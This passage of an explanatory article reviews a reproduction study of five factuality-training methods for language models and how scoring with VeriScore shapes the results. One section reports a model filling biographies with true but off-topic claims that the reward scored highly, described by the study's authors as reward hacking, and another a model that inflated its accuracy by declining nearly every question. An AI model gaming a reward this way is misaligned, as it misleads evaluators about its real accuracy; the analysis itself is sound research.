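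*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* describes a similar mixture, in which part of the reward comes from a checklist of facts prepared before training and another part from a preference reward model. It also penalises excessive length, while the Meta researchers' logarithm rewards additional claims and so encourages longer biographies. A prompt that says only "tell me a bio" gives no reason to prefer either design.

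The binary reward needs no judge, but it doesn't determine what a biography should include either. It gives the same score to every biography without a detected contradiction, so what the model includes depends largely on how it wrote before this training.

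## Five training methods tested again on one benchmark

Each training method described so far used its own choice of model, prompts and checker, so nobody can rank them by their published results. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, which Pratuat Amatya and three colleagues released in October 2026, is the first independent attempt to repeat five of them. Amatya's team rebuilt each method in roughly its original setting, then compared all five on one model and one set of tests.

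Three of the five methods are FLAME, KnowRL, and the claim-counting reward from *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, which Amatya's team calls FactGRPO.

FactAlign (2024) trains without preference pairs. It labels an answer desirable if the answer's F1@100 is above the model's average and undesirable otherwise. It also labels individual sentences. The model then writes new answers, and the process repeats.

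*FAITH* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses short questions with reference answers. The model answers each question several times, and *FAITH* uses the spread of those answers to assign the question one of four "knowledge states", which describe whether the model seems to know the answer and whether its reply reflects that. *FAITH* then adds the state to the prompt and trains the model by reinforcement learning, with a reward between −2 and +2 that depends on the state.

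### Repeating the original experiments

The table compares published results with those of Amatya and colleagues. Arrows point from the value before training to the value after. All figures except the claim counts are percentages or percentage points.

| Method | Measure | Published | Repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | Gain in biography FActScore over standard training | +5.6 | +2.6 |
| FLAME | Win rate against standard training | 51.2 | 37.7 |
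| FactAlign, retrained | Gain in F1@100 | +24.8 | −2.6 |
| KnowRL, released model | Accuracy on the SimpleQA questions it attempted | 1.92 → 4.56 | 2.00 → 5.71 |
| FactGRPO | Biography precision | 25.9 → 47.1 | 35.8 → 36.9 |
| FactGRPO | Supported claims per biography | 10.3 → 14.8 | 12.1 → 10.9 |
| FAITH | Average gain from reinforcement learning on four question sets | +1.20 | +0.33 |

FLAME again raised scores on biographies, but by less than half as much as originally published. The retrained FLAME model scored 54.2%, compared with the 47.9% that Lin and colleagues reported, but the retrained standard model also scored higher than theirs (51.6% compared with 42.3%). The claim that FLAME doesn't reduce helpfulness did not replicate. FLAME's win rate was 37.7%, and correcting for length raised it only to 38.6%. Amatya's team had to replace the reward models, which Lin and colleagues had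 not released, and the judge, which OpenAI had retired. With a single training run, they can't tell whether the substitutes caused the drop.

The team tested both the released FactAlign model and one they retrained. The released model scored 2.7 points higher than the model it started from, with 19% fewer unsupported claims and 6% more supported ones. The retrained model, which was smaller, got worse. The team trained it without the general-purpose preference data that the original recipe mixes in. The FactAlign paper had also found a slight loss without that data, so the two results may not conflict.

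KnowRL's released model repeated its published gain, but the gain means little. On 500 SimpleQA questions, the original model declined 10.2% and got nine right, which is 2.00% of the 449 it attempted. The KnowRL model declined 93.0% and got two right, which is 5.71% of the 35 it attempted. Its score nearly tripled even though it got fewer answers right, and one fewer correct answer would have halved that score. Ren and colleagues, whose version of KnowRL was described earlier, report a smaller rise, from 2.09% to 2.81%, with 40.67% of questions declined, so the released model may not be the one behind those figures.

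Retraining KnowRL could produce the opposite behaviour. Four runs declined to answer 97% to 100% of the time. Two used the settings in the released code, where the learning rate (the size of each training step) is ten times the paper's. The other two skipped the supervised stage that should come first. A run with that stage and the paper's learning rate declined only 0.2% of the time. The reward was essentially the same in every run, so one can't predict from the reward alone whether a model will learn to decline.

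FactGRPO's retraining lasted 400 steps, about a tenth of the original, and the reward barely changed. This is weak evidence about what the full training would do. More surprisingly, the two teams measured different precision for the model before any training, 25.9% and 35.8%, although both used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, biography prompts and the same scoring method. They used different numbers of prompts, which may explain part of the gap.

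The retrained FAITH model refused almost no questions in any of the four sets, although the method had classed between 17% and 56% of the questions as outside the model's knowledge.

### VeriScore and the common test

To compare the five methods on the same benchmark, the team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each one. The main test used 495 biography prompts from the FActScore study, and VeriScore graded the answers.

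FActScore and SAFE split everything in a text into claims, including opinions, advice and trivia such as "3.2 is a number". *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) presents a three-step method meant to fix this problem.

1. A language model goes through the answer one sentence at a time, with up to three sentences before and one after for context. It extracts only verifiable claims, meaning those that describe a single event or state, with whatever details of time and place they need.
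2. A program enters each claim into Google as a search query and keeps up to ten results, each with its title, link and short excerpt.
3. A language model decides whether the results support every part of the claim.

Song and colleagues asked three raters which list of claims, VeriScore's or SAFE's, had less unverifiable content. The raters chose VeriScore's in 93% of cases.

VeriScore's "unsupported" label covers both claims that the search results contradict and those they don't settle. When annotators checked 320 claims from several kinds of text, they found 55% supported, 42% unsettled and under 3% contradicted. So most claims that count against a model are ones that ten search excerpts failed to confirm, which is much weaker evidence of a falsehood than a contradiction.

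The next table gives the results of Amatya and colleagues for the 490 prompts on which they could compare every model. Precision and F1@20 are percentages. "Filtered" means a language model judged whether each claim was relevant to the prompt, and irrelevant claims earned no credit. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the untrained model, after correction for the number of comparisons.

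| Model | Claims | Supported claims | Precision | Precision, filtered | F1@20, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 27.6 | 12.0 | 35.1 | 28.3 | 32.5 |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 33.8 | 29.4 | 32.4 |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 34.3 | 28.4 | 32.6 |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 28.1* | 23.7* | 29.1* |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 10.1 | 34.2 | 30.1 | 34.2* |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 37.4 | 37.2* | 3.6* |

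FAITH has the highest precision because its biographies average only three words, compared with 274 for the untrained model. A model like this might answer a question about Marie Curie with "a physicist", which is one supported claim and so has 100% precision. But with K at 20, its recall is 1/20 and its F1@20 is under 10%. FAITH's biographies already averaged three words after supervised fine-tuning on short reference answers, so the short length came from imitating those answers.

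FAITH's precision also depends on the rule that an answer with no claims scores zero, because many of FAITH's answers make no claims. On a second set of prompts, the 253 fact-seeking instructions in Alpaca-Fact, its precision was 10.1% under this rule and 78.1% when the team left out answers without claims.

FactGRPO's lead of 1.7 points in filtered F1@20 is the only other significant gain in the biography test. Before filtering, it scored 38.3% against 37.0% for the untrained model, a difference that was not significant, and its average precision and recall were both slightly lower. Average F1@20 can rise while average precision and recall fall, because VeriScore calculates F1@20 for each biography and then takes the average. Suppose one model writes two biographies, one with two claims, both supported, and one with 40 claims, 16 of them supported. Its average precision is 70%, its average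 recall 45% and its average F1@20 36%. A second model writes two biographies with 16 claims each, eight of them supported. Its average precision is 50% and its average recall 40%, but its average F1@20 is 44%. A model can therefore raise this score by avoiding very short and very long answers.

The reward probably contributed little to FactGRPO's lead. After supervised fine-tuning and before any reinforcement learning, the model's unfiltered F1@20 was 39.4%, slightly higher than at the end of training. Across the methods, the final training stage changed precision and F1@K by less than three points on either set of long answers, and none of these changes was significant.

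The results on short questions were no better. On TruthfulQA, FactGRPO's accuracy was 18 points below the untrained model's 41.6%, and FAITH's was 25 points below. On 1,000 SimpleQA questions, FactGRPO declined about half as often as the untrained model (41% against 81%) and got 5.2% right instead of 3.4%, but its accuracy on the questions it attempted fell from 18.1% to 8.9%. FLAME declined slightly more often than the untrained model and was right on 21.5% of its attempts, with almost the same number of correct answers overall.

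### True claims about something else

The filtered scores matter because VeriScore gives full credit to filler. When the team asked an early FactGRPO model about Diego Suarez, a garden designer, it answered that it had no information about him, then explained that garden designers plan gardens and consider climate and soil. The precision term of the reward gave this answer 0.93 out of 1. An answer about Alexandre Hohagen that discussed the origin of the name Alexandre scored 0.75, and one about Rangi Te Kanawa that described the soprano Kiri Te Kanawa scored 0.67. A judge model rated none of these answers better than the original model's, but a judgment in their favor would have added only 0.1 to the full reward.

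Amatya and colleagues call this reward hacking, but their figures give little sign that FactGRPO's training taught the model to exploit the reward. A model could learn to do so, because the reward rises with the number of filler claims in an answer. Every method except FAITH produced filler in 178 to 223 of the 490 biographies, and FactGRPO was at the bottom of that range (36% of biographies). Filtering removed an average of 1.4 supported claims from each of the untrained model's biographies and 1.1 from each of FactGRPO's. On Alpaca-Fact, it removed slightly more from FactGRPO's answers (4.4 against 4.0). The untrained model already went off topic when it had little information about a person, and 400 steps of training hardly changed that.

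### The same answers, scored differently

The scoring rules changed the results more than most of the training did. The table shows the untrained model's biography scores, in percentages, under each rule.

| Change in the scoring | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give no credit for irrelevant claims | Precision | 35.1 | 28.3 |
| Check against Wikipedia instead of the web | Precision | 35.1 | 14.0 |
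| Raise K from 5 to 29 | F1@K | 44.2 | 33.1 |

Filtering lowered precision by 4 to 7 points for every model that wrote full biographies. KnowRL's training lowered it by as much, but training changed precision by at most 1.3 points for the rest of these models.

Changing the evidence source from web results to Wikipedia lowered these models' precision by about 20 points, because Wikipedia supported only about two fifths of the claims that web results had supported. An equal drop for every model would not have affected the comparison, but the ranking changed too. FLAME and FactGRPO were slightly behind the untrained model with web evidence and ahead of it with Wikipedia, where FactGRPO's lead was significant. A paper that used only Wikipedia could therefore have reported that FactGRPO makes biographies more precise, which the web evidence would not have supported.

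This doesn't make either source wrong. The Wikipedia check used only the 2023 version of the person's own article, so it would miss a true claim that appears on another page. Web results cover far more, but they may include pages about someone else with the same name. FactGRPO may have shifted towards the kind of fact that encyclopedias record, which would change its biographies without necessarily making them more truthful.

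In an earlier round of scoring, the five models that wrote full biographies ranked in the same order for any K from 5 to 29, although their scores moved by about 11 points. These values came from the usual practice of setting K to the median number of claims across the models in a study. Because FAITH writes so little, including several versions of it lowered the median to 5, which raised every other model's score. Papers also differ in which claims they count. Song and colleagues use the median number of extracted claims, whereas *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses the median number of supported claims. For a set of answers like the untrained model's, K would be roughly 28 under the first method and roughly 12 under the second.

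A small change in K can also determine whether a result is significant. Adding the final FactGRPO model to the pool raised the median for biographies from 20 to 23. With K at 23, the ranking was unchanged, but FactGRPO's gain was no longer significant. The team kept K at 20 so that one model wouldn't change the scores of all the others. That choice is sensible, but it means the only positive result for a full-length biography depends on a difference of three claims in K, which no prompt specifies.

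Some of the variation is noise. When the team ran VeriScore twice on the same answers, it extracted the same claims both times from fewer than half of them. In the FactAlign experiment, scoring one model twice on 64 prompts gave results 1.5 points apart, while the released model's gain was 2.7 points. The team also used a 2026 version of the LongFact test prompts instead of the 2024 version, and this alone shifted the same model's scores by about 19 points.

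### Checking the checker by hand

Two members of the team independently labelled 300 claims, 50 from each of the six models. They saw the prompt, the sentence each claim came from and the evidence, but not VeriScore's verdicts. For web evidence, they agreed with each other on 78% of the claims. Annotators in the FActScore study agreed on 91%, but they had corrected the list of claims first. Here, both annotators judged that 24 of the 300 were not claims. For example, VeriScore had extracted bare song titles and marked them as supported.

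Where the two annotators agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. It therefore errs mainly by rejecting supported claims, so the true precision of these models is probably higher than their scores. The relevance filter was similarly right about 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed, so the drop of 4 to 7 points is probably too large.

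Both rates exclude the claims on which the annotators disagreed, so they describe the easier claims. The annotators also relied on the search results that VeriScore had used, so they could catch errors in how VeriScore interpreted the evidence, but not its failures to find any.

### How checker errors distort a gain

The audit makes it possible to estimate what such errors do to a measured improvement. Let g be the share of a model's claims that really are supported. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe a checker by its sensitivity, s, which is the share of these claims that it accepts, and its specificity, t, which is the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. In these terms, the formula given earlier for FActScore becomes

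observed = (s + t − 1) × g + (1 − t).

If training does not change s or t, the observed gain is the real gain multiplied by s + t − 1.

The audit gives a rough estimate of VeriScore's sensitivity (s) and specificity (t). VeriScore accepted about 43% of the untrained model's claims (12.0 of 27.6). If 97% of the accepted claims and 35% of the rejected ones were supported, the true share of supported claims is about 62%. That makes s about 0.68 and t about 0.97, so s + t − 1 is about 0.65. A true improvement from 50% to 60% would then be measured as 35.5% to 42.0%, a gain of 6.5 points instead of 10. If s and t are the same for both models being compared, VeriScore's errors make a gain look smaller but can't create or reverse one, as long as s + t is greater than 1.

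Unequal rates can do both. If the real share is g for both models, but the checker has rates s₁ and t₁ for the untrained model and s₂ and t₂ for the trained one, then

observed gain = (s₂ − s₁) × g + (t₁ − t₂) × (1 − g).

Suppose both models have 60% of their claims supported, but training leads the model to write about well-documented matters such as prizes and offices instead of childhood and family. Search results confirm such claims more easily, so sensitivity rises from 0.68 to 0.80 while specificity stays at 0.97. The observed score rises from 42.0% to 49.2%. A paper would report a gain of 7.2 points, although the model's accuracy has not changed.

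Lee and colleagues recommend correcting the score by solving the first formula for g:

g = (observed + t − 1) / (s + t − 1).

They estimate s and t from a human-labelled sample. This works if the rates apply to the model being evaluated. If an evaluator used the untrained model's rates for both models in the example, the corrected scores would be 60% and 71%, and the false gain would grow from 7 points to 11.

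*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows this happening with real models. Two judge models graded answers to biology questions with known correct answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the raw grades put it 12.7 points behind with one judge and 11.5 points behind with the other. Both judges were far worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Correcting both models' scores with shared error rates increased Gemma's apparent deficit to 33.0 and 21.8 points. PPI++, using labelled answers from each model separately, correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 14 points instead of 4.8.

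These judges were much less reliable than VeriScore seems to be, so this is an extreme case. In mathematics, where the judges did better, the two models were practically tied, but Gemma was still about 4 points behind in the raw grades. A false difference of that size would be larger than any training gain on the common biography test, except the gain in FAITH's filtered precision.

Biography training is likely to change VeriScore's error rates, because it alters which facts a model mentions and how precisely it states them. The audit can't show whether it did, because Amatya and colleagues report the error rates for all six models together, and 50 claims per model would be too few to compare the models. A percentage based on 50 labels can have a margin of error of 14 points.

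### Limits of the reproduction

The common test doesn't show that the original methods fail. For each method, the team trained an adapter, a small set of added weights, and left the model's own weights fixed. They trained each method once, on one 8-billion-parameter model, and generally for less time than the original developers did. Repeating the training with different random choices might have changed the results by as much as the differences in the table. FactGRPO's published gain of 21 points in biography precision came after full training, and 400 steps with an adapter can't show whether that gain was real.

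FLAME's version in the common test also departs from the idea behind it. Lin and colleagues wanted a model to learn from its own answers so that it wouldn't learn to state facts it doesn't know. To save work, the team reused the training examples from their 70B experiment, so the small Llama 3.1 model learned from answers by the much larger Llama 2. Those answers may contain facts the small model didn't know. The retraining at 70B is the fairer test of FLAME, and it did improve the biography score.

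KnowRL and FAITH had a different problem, because their rewards are designed for short questions with reference answers. The fact-checking part of KnowRL's reward fails on biography prompts because it looks for a Wikipedia page with the same title as the question. Amatya and colleagues argue that testing FAITH on biographies is fair because its developers present it as a general method for factuality. The result shows that FAITH can't be used for biographies in this form, but it provides little evidence about how well the method works on the short questions it was built for.

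The lack of significant gains doesn't prove that training had no effect. The biography test could detect a difference of 1.7 points in F1@20, so it would almost certainly have detected gains as large as the published ones. It could have missed smaller gains, or improvements that VeriScore doesn't measure.

The team wrote to the developers of all five methods about differences between their papers and their released code. Only FAITH's developers had replied when the paper came out. They supplied training data for a final stage that looks up documents to correct the answer, and confirmed that they had lost the settings for the Llama 3 version. The data came too late for the team to include that stage, which accounts for most of FAITH's published gain of about 10 points. As of early October 2026, none of the five groups seems to have published a response.
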